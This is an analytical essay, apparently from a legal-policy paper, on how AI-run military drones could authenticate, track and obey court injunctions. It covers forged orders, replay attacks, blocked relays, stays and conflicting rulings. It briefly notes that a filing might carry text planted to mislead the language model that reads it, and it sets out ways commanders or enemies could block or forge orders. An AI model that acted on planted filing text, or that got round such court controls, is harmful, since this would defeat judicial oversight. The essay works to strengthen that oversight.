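Drones guiding civilians out of a burning district should finish the job, but a rule that a machine may finish any task it has started would also let it complete a deportation flight that a court is trying to stop. In the Alien Enemies Act litigation, an aircraft that completed its mission during the emergency hearing would have put the plaintiffs beyond the court's reach. To comply with the court's order, it would have had to keep them on board and bring them back, fuel permitting.

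So the machine needs a stopping procedure that keeps people alive and leaves the court able to grant what the plaintiffs are asking for. Neither "stop immediately" nor "finish the current task" works as a general rule. Engineers and lawyers would have to write a different procedure for each kind of mission before the mission starts.

### What a safe stop would have to specify

Under one possible stopping plan for the drone unit, the drones lock their weapons and stop recording as soon as a valid order to end the patrols arrives. Each one flies to its base by the shortest cleared route, or to one of several listed landing sites if its battery is too low. Collision avoidance and radio beacons stay on. A drone guiding an ambulance may take up to ten minutes to finish the escort, with a human operator in control. All twenty drones must land within half an hour.

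The plan also has to cover failures. A drone that loses its radio link on the way home still needs a preset place to land, and any drone needs an alternative if its landing site is full of protesters. Somebody must be responsible for the drones after they land, and the plan should name the officer who can authorise a relaunch once a court has lifted the order.

Stopping in stages would often be better than a single cut-off. The Supreme Court noted that Cooper's shutdown condition did not reduce power gradually, unlike the Navy's own safety procedure, which reduced the sonar in steps as an animal came closer. A drone unit could similarly lock its weapons within a second, turn off its cameras within a minute and land its drones within half an hour. The weapons would come first because they are the most dangerous part and the quickest to disable.

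The same procedure should run when a human tells the machine to shut off, because a drone above a crowd has to land safely no matter who orders it to stop. The procedure needs a firm time limit, or a machine could keep postponing its shutdown by finding more things to make safe. The operators should also be able to cut the procedure short and accept the consequences.

Judges would benefit from seeing the plan before they write an order. The government could file it at the start of a lawsuit, and the judge could adopt it, shorten the deadlines or remove exceptions that seemed too generous. This would serve some of the same purpose as Cooper's visit to the destroyer, in much less time. Parts of the plan might have to stay secret, though, because an enemy who knew how the drones stopped could exploit it. Lawfare lists secrecy among its open questions about building legal limits into military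 AI. The sonar case raised a smaller version of this problem, because Cooper's public order revealed that American ships would be practising at a quarter of their normal power in surface ducting, where submarine crews train to hide.

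## Who would tell the machine that a ruling is genuine?

The drone unit's stopping plan starts when a valid order arrives, so the planning agent must be able to tell a real order from a forged one. Engineers call this authentication, which means proving that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it.

A court order could reach the machine by four routes. The military's own lawyers could relay it, as they relayed the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" injunction. The court could sign it digitally and send it straight to the machine. Several independent bodies could each confirm it, and the machine would act once enough of them agreed. Or the machine could read the court's docket, most of which is public. The table lists who could interfere with each route.

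| Route | Who could block a genuine order | Who could insert a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers relay it | The lawyers, their superiors and whoever runs the unit's network | The same people, or an intruder in the military's network |
| The court signs and sends it | Whoever runs the radio link or controls the list of keys the machine trusts | A court insider, a thief who has the court's key, or whoever controls the list of trusted keys |
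| Two of three bodies confirm it | Any two of the bodies, or one superior who controls two | Any two of the bodies, or one superior who controls two |
| The machine reads the docket | Court staff, the courts' contractors, an attacker, or whoever controls the machine's connection | A court insider, or an intruder who can write to the docket |

### How people forge court orders

The best evidence on forged court orders comes from the internet, where an order can get an embarrassing page removed from search results. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2021) studied orders that people had sent to Google and other companies. His blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, reports about 700 legitimate-looking orders from American libel cases between 2012 and mid-October 2016. He also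 found more than 200 cases that were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious, including over 90 apparent forgeries, a few of them from after that period.

One forgery purported to be a Florida judgment against a business reporter. The case number was real but belonged to a different lawsuit, and the company named as plaintiff had never sued her. Google removed her article from its search results. Volokh thinks Google catches most forgeries, because it seems to check most orders against court records.

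Other tricks would pass that check because the orders really did come from a court. In about 30 cases, the plaintiff seems to have invented a defendant and filed a confession in that person's name, which the judge accepted. In about 60 others, the plaintiff made no real attempt to find the defendant, who therefore never turned up to object. These tricks would be hard to repeat against a drone unit, because the defendant would be the Secretary of Defense, and the Justice Department would appear for him. But a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side, so a fraudulent lawsuit might still ground the unit briefly.

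Volokh's figures don't show how often anyone would forge an order to a military machine. The forgers he describes mostly wanted to protect somebody's reputation, and some of their work looked home-made. A foreign intelligence service would presumably forge orders more convincingly. Even so, forging a paper order takes little skill. Criminals have copied a judge's signature from a scan of a valid order and pasted it into a fake, according to *The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act*, a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office. CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders* mentions people who used fakes to get wiretaps on romantic interests.

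### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. For example, a clerk in Oregon could sign a restraining order against drone patrols this way.

The clerk's computer runs the text through a hash function, a formula that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint. The computer then combines the fingerprint with the court's private key, a long secret number, to produce the signature, which it attaches to the order.

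When the order arrives, the planning agent calculates the fingerprint for itself from the text it received. It then uses the court's public key, a matching number that anyone may hold, to test whether the signature fits that fingerprint. If m is the order, H the hash function, k the private key and K the public key, the court computes

s = Sign(k, H(m))

and the agent accepts the order only if Verify(K, H(m), s) comes out true. If somebody has changed the text or signed with a different key, the test fails.

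The agent also has to verify that K belongs to the court. It does this with a certificate, a small file that links K to the court and is signed by an authority the agent already trusts. If a thief copies the private key, the authority revokes the certificate by adding it to a public list of invalid certificates. The agent needs a recent copy of that list, or it will keep accepting orders signed by the thief.

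Nuclear forces also have to authenticate orders. In general terms, they use secret codes that the sender and the recipient hold in advance. That works between a president and a missile crew, who are supposed to be on the same side. It would work badly between a court and an army, because officers who held the court's code to check its orders could also use it to forge them. The army could safely hold a public key instead, since a public key can check signatures but can't make them.

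### What an order needs besides a signature

A valid signature shows that the order came from someone with the court's key, but not that the court meant to issue it. The draft that Judge Wingate's staff filed by mistake would have passed that check on the signature.

A signature also doesn't show that an order is new. Suppose a judge bans the patrols in March and lifts the ban in April, and in June somebody sends the agent the March order again. The text hasn't changed, so the signature still passes. Security engineers call this a replay attack. To defend against it, the court can give each order a serial number, and the agent can keep a permanent record of the numbers it has handled and refuse to act on the same one twice. If the court numbers its orders to each unit in sequence, the agent can also detect a missing order. For example, if it receives number 7 straight after number 5, it can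 request number 6.

An expiry time limits the damage from an old order that resurfaces. Under Rule 65, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side already has one, normally at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. But an expiry time also lets anyone who can block the extension end the ban. The agent also needs a clock that its operators can't change, or a commander could end a ban by setting the date forward two weeks.

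The court's later orders need the same protection. A forged ban can only ground the drones, but a forged notice that the court has lifted a ban would put them back in the air while the ban is still in force. Such a notice is more useful to a disobedient commander than to an enemy.

### The American bill on signed court orders

Congress has considered requiring digital signatures on some court orders. Wyden and two other senators introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* in the US Senate in July 2021. According to the bill, the government already digitally signs every bill on the congressional website, and subpoenas from the federal cybersecurity agency must carry a digital signature to be valid. Courts had been slower to adopt digital signatures. The bill would have given government standards-writers two years to draft technical rules, and required federal courts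 to digitally sign the covered orders starting about six years after the courts adopted those rules.

The bill would not have covered an injunction against the drone patrols, because it dealt with orders to outsiders, such as a telephone company that must help with a wiretap, and not orders to the parties in a case. It did cover secret surveillance orders and some warrants from military courts, so its sponsors evidently thought that signatures could work with sensitive material.

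Some of the bill's arrangements would be risky if Congress copied them for orders against the executive. The General Services Administration, an executive agency, would have offered to hold long-term signing keys for courts that did not want to hold their own. If a court's signing system failed, the Attorney General could have certified that an order was authentic and had it delivered by hand. This makes sense for wiretaps, because the government usually wants the phone company to comply. But in a lawsuit over a military deployment, the Attorney General's department would be defending the Pentagon, and the agency with the keys would answer to the president whose deployment was being challenged. Courts would need to hold their own keys, and someone outside the executive would have to step in when the system failed. Under the bill, for example, the Chief Justice could have waived the signature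 requirement for 30 days at a time if the technology failed at five or more courts.

The bill would also have protected people from contempt for ignoring a covered order that arrived without a signature or an approved substitute. That rule would be too generous for a commander, because Rule 65(d) binds him once he has notice of an injunction, even if the missing signature might be a good reason for the machine to keep flying.

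ProPublica's page tracking the bill, *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021), lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Relaying an order or sending it direct

If military lawyers relay the order, an enemy has to break into the military's network to forge one. Anyone who can do that could probably also impersonate the commander and tell the drones to land, so the feature adds little new risk. The network can be breached, though. *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion* (Greig, 2026) lists the Defense Department among several federal bodies breached within about three months.

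This route is weak because the people who relay the order work for the defendant. Lawfare's research agenda lists "politicization of the Judge Advocate General's Corps", the military's legal service, among worrying recent trends. A lawyer can delay an order without refusing to pass it on, for example by spending a day studying whether it applies to the unit while the drones keep flying.

India's Supreme Court chose a more direct way to send orders to prisons. In July 2021, Chief Justice N. V. Ramana asked why officials were "still looking at the skies for pigeons to deliver our orders", in response to a report in The Hindu about 13 prisoners in Agra, some of whom had been in jail for up to two decades. According to Deccan Herald, Ramana explained that the court had granted bail, but prison officials waited for certified paper copies, which took three days to arrive. That September, the court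 approved an electronic system called FASTER (Fast and Secured Transmission of Electronic Records). A court officer digitally signs a copy of the order and sends it over a secure channel. Asianet Newsable reports that only approved email addresses can take part and that the system had 73 nodal officers, the contacts who handle the messages.

Calcutta High Court's *Standing Order* records that the judges also told prisons and other recipients to amend their rules to recognise the electronic copies and comply with them. Before that, a jailer could have received an authentic email and still waited for the paper copy. A drone unit would need a similar change, because a commander whose regulations recognise only orders from his superiors could treat the court's message as information rather than an order.

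FASTER also sent orders to prisons that were slow, but the accounts don't suggest that they wanted to keep men whom the court had released. A court in a dispute with the military might lack that advantage. In the drone unit, the court's message would cross a radio network that the military runs, and a hostile operator could drop it. A signature can't prevent this, but the machine could send the court a signed receipt. If no receipt came back within ten minutes, the judge could summon the government's lawyers the same hour. In Portland, by contrast, the emails about the soldiers' shift came to light only at the trial.

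The military would also control the list of public keys that the machine trusts. A technician could delete the court's key, so that every genuine order failed verification, or replace it with one the unit had generated. The court could check for this by occasionally sending a harmless test order and asking for a receipt. That would catch a careless technician, but not one who waited to tamper with the key until just before an important order.

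### Reading the docket

Google's check against court records suggests a simpler method, in which the planning agent looks at the docket every few minutes for new orders in cases about its unit. The court would not have to send the machine anything. Outsiders could also see the order, so officials could hardly claim it never existed.

The federal courts' filing system is a poor foundation for verifying rulings. In August 2025 the judiciary announced extra protections after what US Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025) calls "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature". A week later Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) cited an internal report that the attackers had had access for multiple years. They had used stolen passwords and a flaw in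 an outdated server, and had searched specifically for sealed records. Two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state group. The courts had not begun to introduce multifactor authentication, a basic precaution that requires more than a password to log in, until May 2025.

The evidence that intruders changed anything in the federal court filing system is thin. CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* repeats a claim by an unnamed Politico source that about a dozen dockets were altered. But an intruder with the passwords of a user who can file documents might be able to add a forged order as well as read real ones. Lawyers also file drafts of the orders they hope the judge will sign, and an agent that mistook a draft for a signed order would be obeying one of the parties. A filing might even contain text meant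 to mislead the language model that reads it.

The docket also goes offline. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Notice Regarding the Unavailability of the Case Management/Electronic Case Filing System (CM/ECF)* (2026) announced 60 hours of maintenance over a weekend in July 2026. That September, technical errors kept some users of PACER, the public website for federal court records, from reading certain dockets for parts of two days, according to *PACER Experiences Outages Of Some Court Dockets* (Perez, 2026). The system may improve, since the judiciary is raising PACER fees to pay for a possible $800 million upgrade, according to *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* (Eslinger, 2026).

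An attacker could keep a patrol in the air by blocking the courts' messages, without forging anything. In October 2026 a cyberattack halted the notices that federal bankruptcy courts send to creditors and others. BAE Systems, a large arms manufacturer, runs the notice system for the courts. Greig reports that the courts declared an emergency and let judges extend deadlines, and that the system took about two weeks to come back online. If a similar attack kept an order to stop a patrol from arriving for two weeks, a judge couldn't undo the patrols flown in that time by extending a deadline.

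### When two relays out of three must agree

Engineers could avoid depending on any one route by having three relays check each order and letting the machine act when at least two accept it as genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that each relay accepts a forged order 1% of the time and misses a genuine one 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The machine would then accept about 0.03% of forged orders and miss about 0.7% of genuine ones.

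A forgery succeeds if exactly two relays accept it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A genuine order fails if at least two relays miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The machine makes both kinds of mistake less often than a single relay would. Other voting rules make one kind less common but the other more common.

| Relays that must confirm the order | Chance that a forgery succeeds | Chance that a genuine order fails |
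|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Two of three, when two relays always agree | 1% | 5% |

The last row describes two relays that answer to the same superior. If they always vote the same way, they form a majority by themselves, so the third relay never matters and the error rates return to 1% and 5%. Even if they follow their superior in only one case out of ten and judge separately in the rest, a forgery succeeds about 0.13% of the time, roughly four times as often as with full independence.

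The arithmetic also covers only accidental failures. A superior who decides to block an order will make both relays who work under him miss it every time, not 5% of the time. The choice of relays therefore matters more than their accuracy. The Pentagon's general counsel and the army's senior lawyer would make a bad pair, since both work under the Secretary of Defense. A court clerk, a military lawyer and the Government Publishing Office, which signs the bills on Congress's website, would be better because they come from three branches of government.

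Separate institutions can still share a weakness if they use the same software. In March 2026 an intruder got into C-Track, a case management program owned by a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters. NHPR's *NH Supreme Court data breached in North American cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that the breach reached court systems in 11 American states, Canada and the Virgin Islands, and that the company did not notice it until June 30. New Hampshire's lower courts were unaffected because they did not use the program. If three relays all verified orders with one company's software, a single intruder could get a false order past all of them.

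Signatures remove much of the need for voting. If the court signs an order, the machine can check for itself whether the order is genuine, and the relays only have to deliver it. The machine can then accept a signed copy from any of the three relays, so an order fails to arrive only if all three lose it. If each relay loses 5% of orders, that happens about once in 8,000 orders. A dishonest relay can't turn a fake into a valid order. Most of the remaining danger is that someone could steal the signing key. The court could reduce that risk by requiring two signatures, one from the judge and one from the clerk, made with keys stored in different places. Nuclear forces similarly require two people to act together.

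### Sealed and classified rulings

A judge may keep secret an order that reveals, for example, where a unit is based or how its drones find people. Judges have good reasons to keep such orders off the internet. After the breach, more than 20 federal courts announced within days that nobody could view sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reports that the federal court in southern Florida had already required paper copies of sealed criminal filings.

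Court Watch found that courts had replaced sealed filings with a one-page notice telling readers to contact the court. The notice could remain even after a judge had unsealed the document. A planning agent that relied on the docket would find nothing useful there. When a reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for papers that would once have been public, the clerks replaced the notice with the real filing in half the cases. To make such a request, the agent would need somebody to telephone the clerk.

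Volokh raised a related problem with sealed orders that people send to websites. The recipient can't compare the order with the court's file, because the court will say only that the file is sealed. He suggested that courts provide a way to confirm that a copy matches the original. A digital signature would largely meet this need, since the machine can check a signed order without anyone publishing it. The court could also publish only the order's fingerprint. Anyone who holds the order can calculate its fingerprint and compare the two, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. Because court orders use predictable wording, an outsider might still try thousands of likely versions until one matched. A long random number in each order would prevent that.

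Classified rulings are harder to deliver to the machine because of the security around them. A former official told Bloomberg Government, in *Foreign Actor's Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data*, that classified material generally gets extra layers of protection and that the breach of ordinary dockets probably did not expose it. If a courier carries a paper order into a secure building, someone inside has to enter it into the unit's system and can delay it. The clerk could print the text and its digital signature as a barcode, which would let the machine detect any change. Someone would still have to scan the page, so the court would still want a receipt.

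### Weapons out of radio contact

Some machines can't receive orders for a while. An enemy may jam a drone's radio, and an underwater vehicle may stay silent for days to avoid detection. India's court faced a milder version of this problem with prisons. Supreme Court of India (2021) asked the states whether their prisons had adequate internet, and the judges later ordered the states to provide it where it was missing. Lokmat Times reports that state nodal officers would pass the orders on until then. A military unit could similarly have an officer load new court orders into each machine when it returned to base, and check again just before launch.

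This would be enough for a drone that lands every forty minutes to change its battery, but a machine that stays out for a month also needs a rule for what to do when no messages arrive. A rule to continue would let a commander keep it working by cutting the radio, while a rule to stop would let an enemy halt it with a jammer.

The designers could instead put a time limit on the commander's authorisation. In the permission rule, the set of authorised acts, A, would become empty after, say, six hours unless the machine made contact, received any new court orders and got a fresh authorisation. The longest delay between a ruling and compliance would then be about six hours plus the time needed to stop safely, which is less than the delay in Portland. Jamming would still ground the machine eventually, so the limit should depend on the mission. Six hours might suit a patrol over an American city,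 where the military has little reason to be out of radio contact for long. An underwater vehicle in a war might need weeks, and a court order could not reach it during that time.

A disconnected machine also can't receive a warning that someone has stolen the court's key. If it receives a signed order by a brief local transmission, it has to check the key against its last copy of the revocation list, which may be weeks old. It could obey the order and confirm it when it next makes contact, unless stopping would leave somebody undefended.

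### An enemy who wants the machines to stop

Lawfare's agenda also raises the question of how anyone can be confident that an adversary would not exploit legal limits built into military AI. If a judge's order could stop the machines, an adversary would try to forge one. It would not matter to him if the forgery were discovered an hour later, as long as the machines were grounded when his attack began. Audits, receipts and public dockets, which deter officials who fear exposure, would therefore not deter him.

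One partial defence against forged orders is to have the machine check with the court over a separate channel and wait a few minutes for a denial before it obeys. Only the court should be able to deny an order, because a commander with that power could call every injunction a forgery. The delay would do little harm in a lawsuit over city patrols. But an enemy who could jam the second channel could still stop the machine with a forged order. If the machine instead kept running when it got no answer, a commander could block the channel to avoid a genuine order.

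The designers can't protect fully against both the enemy and the commander, but they can balance the two risks differently for different weapons. Courts are most likely to stop a deployment at home, where a foreign army gains least from a few hours without drones. For those units, one valid signature from a listed court could be enough. Air defences and weapons facing a foreign army could require two signatures and confirmation over a second channel, though genuine orders would then sometimes arrive late. The military could also give each unit its own list of courts and keys, so that one stolen key could not ground every drone in the country at once.

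## What should it do when rulings are stayed, appealed or in conflict?

Once a planning agent has confirmed that an order is genuine, it still has to find out whether the order is in force. In Portland, Judge Immergut issued two restraining orders against the National Guard deployment, an appeals court suspended only the first, and she then issued a preliminary injunction and a permanent one, all within five weeks. An agent that obeyed only the latest document it had received would have launched its drones on October 20, 2025, while the second restraining order still applied.

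### The life of an order

An injunction often starts as a temporary restraining order. According to the Congressional Research Service, a preliminary injunction then preserves the existing situation until the case ends. If the plaintiffs win, the judge may issue a permanent injunction, which lasts until any expiry date or until a court changes or overturns it.

The government can appeal an injunction immediately, but the injunction normally remains in force unless the government also obtains a stay. Some judges delay an injunction to leave time for that request, as Breyer did for ten days in the Los Angeles case.

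A court that needs time to read the filings can grant an administrative stay, a short pause that need not reflect any view about who should win. *168. The Cambodia Bombing Case* describes one that Justice Brett Kavanaugh issued in July 2025, which paused a voting-rights ruling to give the Supreme Court more time to decide. Vladeck thinks it may also have hinted at a longer stay to come. The ruling has no force during either kind of stay, so a machine can ignore such hints.

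A stay can also leave an order out of date. In February 2025 a trial judge gave the Trump administration until 11:59 p.m. the next day to pay out certain foreign-aid funds. Chief Justice Roberts suspended the order shortly before the deadline. A week later the full court declined to keep blocking it, but the deadline had passed, so the justices told the trial judge to clarify what the government now had to do. A planning agent could not have worked that out itself. This problem arises mainly with orders that require an act by a certain date, which is another reason to leave those orders to humans.

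### A procedure for tracking orders

The agent could keep a ledger of every order that concerns its unit. Each entry would record the court, the forbidden acts, the people and units the order covers, its start and end times, and any other order it acts on. An order is live at a given moment if it meets three conditions:

- It has started and has not expired.
- No court has reversed or withdrawn it.
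- No live stay suspends it.

The third condition repeats the word "live" because a court can lift a stay. The agent has to work out whether the stay is live before it can tell whether the injunction is.

It would then follow these steps whenever a message arrived:

1. Check that the message is genuine and that no earlier one is missing.
2. If it is an injunction, enter its terms paragraph by paragraph, with the start and end times.
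3. If it is a stay, a change or a reversal, find the order or paragraph that it names. Confirm that it comes from the same court or from a higher one in that case, then update that entry and no other.
4. Put every act that a live order forbids into F, the set of forbidden acts in the permission rule, and refuse those acts.
5. When a ban ends, keep the drones on the ground until a human authorises new flights.
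6. While out of contact, keep applying every ban that was live at the last contact, even if its end date passes.

The ledger needs to record each paragraph of an order separately because courts often suspend only part of an order, as Immergut did with her final Oregon judgment. An agent that recorded that judgment as a single item would have been wrong about one part of it.

The sixth step covers out-of-date information. If the agent misses a stay, it keeps the drones on the ground when they could lawfully fly. If it misses an extension of a ban, the drones fly a patrol that a judge has forbidden. The first mistake is usually easier to put right, at least over an American city, so a commander who hears on the radio that the government has won a stay would have to wait for the signed copy. But the agent can't apply a ban it has never received, so the commander's authorisation still needs a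 time limit.

An order's status can also change under court rules without any document naming that order. In some courts, for example, a decision to rehear a case vacates the earlier ruling. The agent should not have to know all such rules. A clerk could send it a signed notice of each change, stating which paragraphs are in force and from what time.

### The bombing of Cambodia

In 1973 American courts reversed themselves on a military operation faster than the military could react. American troops had left Vietnam, but President Nixon was still bombing neighbouring Cambodia. Congress had cut off funding for the bombing from August 15. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers sued to stop it sooner, arguing that Congress had never authorised it.

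On July 25 Judge Orrin Judd, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn, agreed with them. His injunction, quoted in Marshall (1973), *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, barred Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and two other officials from "releasing any bombs which may fall in Cambodia". Vladeck calls it the first injunction in American history against an ongoing military operation. Judd delayed its effect until July 27, and the appeals court stayed it that day.

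The plaintiffs asked Justice Thurgood Marshall, who handled emergency requests from that appeals court, to lift the stay. He refused on August 1, although he thought the bombing might well be unconstitutional, because he did not believe he should decide such a large question alone. Their lawyer, Burt Neuborne, then went to Justice William O. Douglas at his summer cottage in Washington State. Douglas heard the case in nearby Yakima on August 3 and lifted the stay. The Supreme Court released his order at 9:30 the next morning. The government went back to Marshall, who stayed Judd's injunction himself that afternoon after telephoning the seven other justices, who all agreed with him.

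The table shows what an agent following the procedure above would have done if it had controlled the bombers. Times are for Washington, D.C.

| Date in 1973 | What the courts did | Was the ban live? | What the agent would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Judd banned the bombing from July 27 | Not yet | Recorded the ban and its start time |
| July 27 | The appeals court stayed the ban | Not after the stay | Carried on, or resumed with fresh authorisation if the ban had started first |
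| August 1 | Marshall left the stay in place | No | Carried on |
| August 3 | Douglas decided to lift the stay | Not until the court released his order | Carried on |
| August 4, 9:30 a.m. | The court released Douglas's order | Yes | Stopped dropping bombs and recalled the aircraft |
| August 4, mid-afternoon | Marshall stayed the ban | No | Waited for a human to authorise new flights |

The bombing continued throughout. TIME's *The Odd Pause That Wasn't* reported that Douglas's ban lasted six hours and ten minutes, not quite long enough to stop the raids.

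Historians of the case disagree about why operations continued. Vladeck writes that the military "appears to have ignored" Douglas. Boden, in *The most unorthodox dissent*, says that nobody had yet properly served (formally delivered) the order. Neuborne himself rejects the word "ignored". In Just Security's *No, the Defense Department Did Not “Ignore” a Judicial Order*, he writes that the Pentagon had prepared instructions to suspend the bombing and would have sent them once the order reached Schlesinger. He quotes a Pentagon official who wrote that month that "rapid dissemination of the order would have occurred".

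Neuborne's account of the preparations is believable, because he lost the case and had no obvious reason to flatter the Pentagon. But the official was only describing what would have happened. The lack of formal service is also a weak excuse, because Rule 65(d) requires only actual notice. The government plainly knew about the order, even if nobody had handed it to Schlesinger, since its lawyers had argued before Douglas on Friday and were asking Marshall to undo his decision on Saturday. If an agent had received signed orders directly, this dispute could not have arisen, and the bombing would have paused for about six hours.

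It is hard to say how much harm the pause would have done. The government argued that a sudden halt would damage important foreign policy goals, but Marshall noted that the government had produced no sworn statement from a responsible official to support this. He also thought judges had little expertise to assess the claim.

The agent would not have prevented the worst event of that week, because no ban was in force when it happened. Less than 36 hours after the justices overruled Douglas, an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the town centre of Neak Loeung and killed at least 137 people, most of them civilians. The appeals court took up the case on August 8 and ruled for the government, two to one. According to TIME, Chief Justice Warren Burger refused to call a special session, and the bombing could continue until Congress's deadline.

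In his dissent, published with Marshall (1973), in *Schlesinger v. Holtzman*, Douglas argued that Marshall's stay was unlawful because one justice could not undo another's order and the full court could act only with at least six justices present. He did not count telephone calls as a meeting. An agent trying to decide which of the two justices outranked the other would have been stuck. The ledger makes that decision unnecessary, because Douglas removed the appeals court's stay and Marshall then placed a new stay on Judd's injunction, so the agent could record both. It might have been enforcing a void stay, but a machine is in no position to decide whether the Supreme Court had a quorum.

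### The National Guard in Oregon and California

The Oregon orders would have tested the ledger more thoroughly. Immergut's first order, on October 4, 2025, covered only Oregon's own National Guard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Sends California Guard to Oregon After Court Setback* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that about 100 California soldiers landed in Portland after midnight and about 100 more by early the next evening. Hegseth also called up as many as 400 from Texas.

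Under the first order, a planning agent in an Oregon unit would have stopped, while one in a California unit would have carried on. An agent that extended the ban to units outside its text would be acting on its own view of the judge's purpose, even though Immergut thought the new deployment appeared to contravene her order directly. She extended the ban herself that same evening with a second order, which covered federalised troops from any state or Washington, D.C., according to Salem Reporter's *Federal judge bars Trump administration from sending any National Guard troops* (2025).

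The judge gave the second ruling orally, according to the City of Portland (2025). A government lawyer at an emergency hearing can phone the Pentagon immediately, but the agent has to wait for a signed order. A court that uses this system would need a clerk ready to sign a one-line version as soon as the judge rules.

On October 20 a three-judge appeals panel stayed the first order. A government lawyer then argued that Immergut had a duty to follow the panel's decision and drop the second order too. The state replied that the second order raised harder legal questions and warned of a "see-saw" in which troops might arrive one day and have to leave the next, according to OPB's *Federal judge once again weighing whether to allow National Guard in Portland* (2025). The government's argument was plausible, but the second order remained in force until a court acted on it, so the drones would have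 stayed on the ground.

The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case before new judges, which left the deployment barred, as ABC57's *Federal judge extends order blocking Trump from deploying National Guard troops* reported. The Spokesman-Review reported that Immergut had extended both restraining orders by 14 days and that they expired on successive nights in early November. The first order's expiry alone would not have allowed any deployment, because the second also covered Oregon's troops. She replaced the orders with a preliminary injunction and then, on November 7, a permanent one.

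In her final ruling, Immergut confirmed reports that soldiers had stayed on duty after the first order. She was "deeply troubled" that the administration had kept them there "in violation" of her order (Wilson and Wiley, 2025, *Federal judge permanently blocks Trump from deploying National Guard to Portland*). She also questioned the government's explanation that it had needed time to pass the message on. Rachel VanLandingham, a law professor and retired Air Force officer, told Wilson and Wiley that even an honest mistake would show a worrying lack of command and control.

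In California, the higher court changed its mind. Breyer blocked the Los Angeles deployment in June 2025, three months before his ruling on the Posse Comitatus Act. Three appeals judges stayed that order because they thought courts owed the president great deference on when to call up the Guard. On December 23, the Supreme Court refused, for the time being, to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) quotes the majority as saying the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for using the military to execute the laws there.

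The Illinois ruling bound nobody in California, so an AI agent there would have kept acting as before. Eight days later the government dropped its request to stay a newer order by Breyer, and the appeals court let that order take effect. Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026) reports that the order returned command of the state's Guard to Governor Gavin Newsom.

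Such an order affects who may authorise flights as well as which flights are forbidden. The agent's safest response is to stop accepting authorisations from federal officers and do nothing more. Newsom's officers would then take over the unit through an ordinary human procedure. If the agent transferred control itself, a stranger could use a forged order to take over the unit.

On October 23, 2026, the same three judges ruled, two to one, that the deployment had been unlawful. The Los Angeles Times reports that one of Trump's appointees joined the majority. Trump's other appointee on the panel, Judge Mark Bennett, dissented because the government had wanted to drop its appeal, according to FOX 11's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. No procedure for tracking orders can correct the courts' mistakes. An agent that obeyed the 2025 stay would have helped with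 a deployment that the panel first allowed and later found unlawful, and human officers who relied on the stay were in the same position.

### When two courts disagree

Appeals settle disagreements between a lower court and the court above it. But two trial courts in different states may both rule on the same unit, and neither outranks the other.

If both issue prohibitions, the agent can always obey both. Let F₁ be the acts that the first court forbids and F₂ the acts that the second forbids. The agent combines them:

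F = F₁ ∪ F₂

When court orders conflict, the AI avoids everything that any of them forbids. If one judge bans flights below 400 feet and another bans flights above 400 feet, the drones stay on the ground, which may be a bad result but violates neither order.

A prohibition and a command to do the same act can't be reconciled this way. If one judge forbids a patrol and another requires it, the unit will disobey one of them whatever it does. Under the permission rule, the agent refuses the patrol, and the officials the second judge named have to explain themselves and ask a higher court to resolve the conflict.

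Judges can also word a command as a prohibition, for example by forbidding the military to withdraw the drones that guard a group of witnesses. A simple test is whether leaving a drone switched off would violate the order. If it would, the order is a command, and humans have to carry it out.

American courts produced a conflict much like this on April 7, 2023. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk in Texas suspended the Food and Drug Administration's approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug, but put his ruling on hold for a week. The same day, Judge Thomas Rice in Washington State barred the agency from changing the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia. In practice, the Texas ruling would remove the legal basis for selling a drug whose availability Rice had told the agency to preserve. Formally, the agency could have complied with both rulings by doing nothing, because Kacsmaryk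 had not ordered it to act. The Supreme Court suspended the Texas ruling two weeks later.

Suppose one judge suspended the memorandum behind the drone patrols and another forbade officials to reduce the patrols. An agent that responded only to injunctions would keep the drones flying if its commander wanted it to, because the first ruling was not an injunction and the second was consistent with what the commander wanted. If the first judge then issued an injunction against the patrols, the agent would land the drones despite the second judge's order.

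The price of this design is that the strictest court governs until a higher one acts. The government has to win every case, while its opponents need to win only one. If five groups of plaintiffs sue over the same patrol and each has a 20 percent chance of an injunction, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. Plaintiffs who can choose their judge will do better than that. The Supreme Court's restriction of relief to the parties in *Trump v. CASA* helps, because separate cities would mostly win separate local bans.

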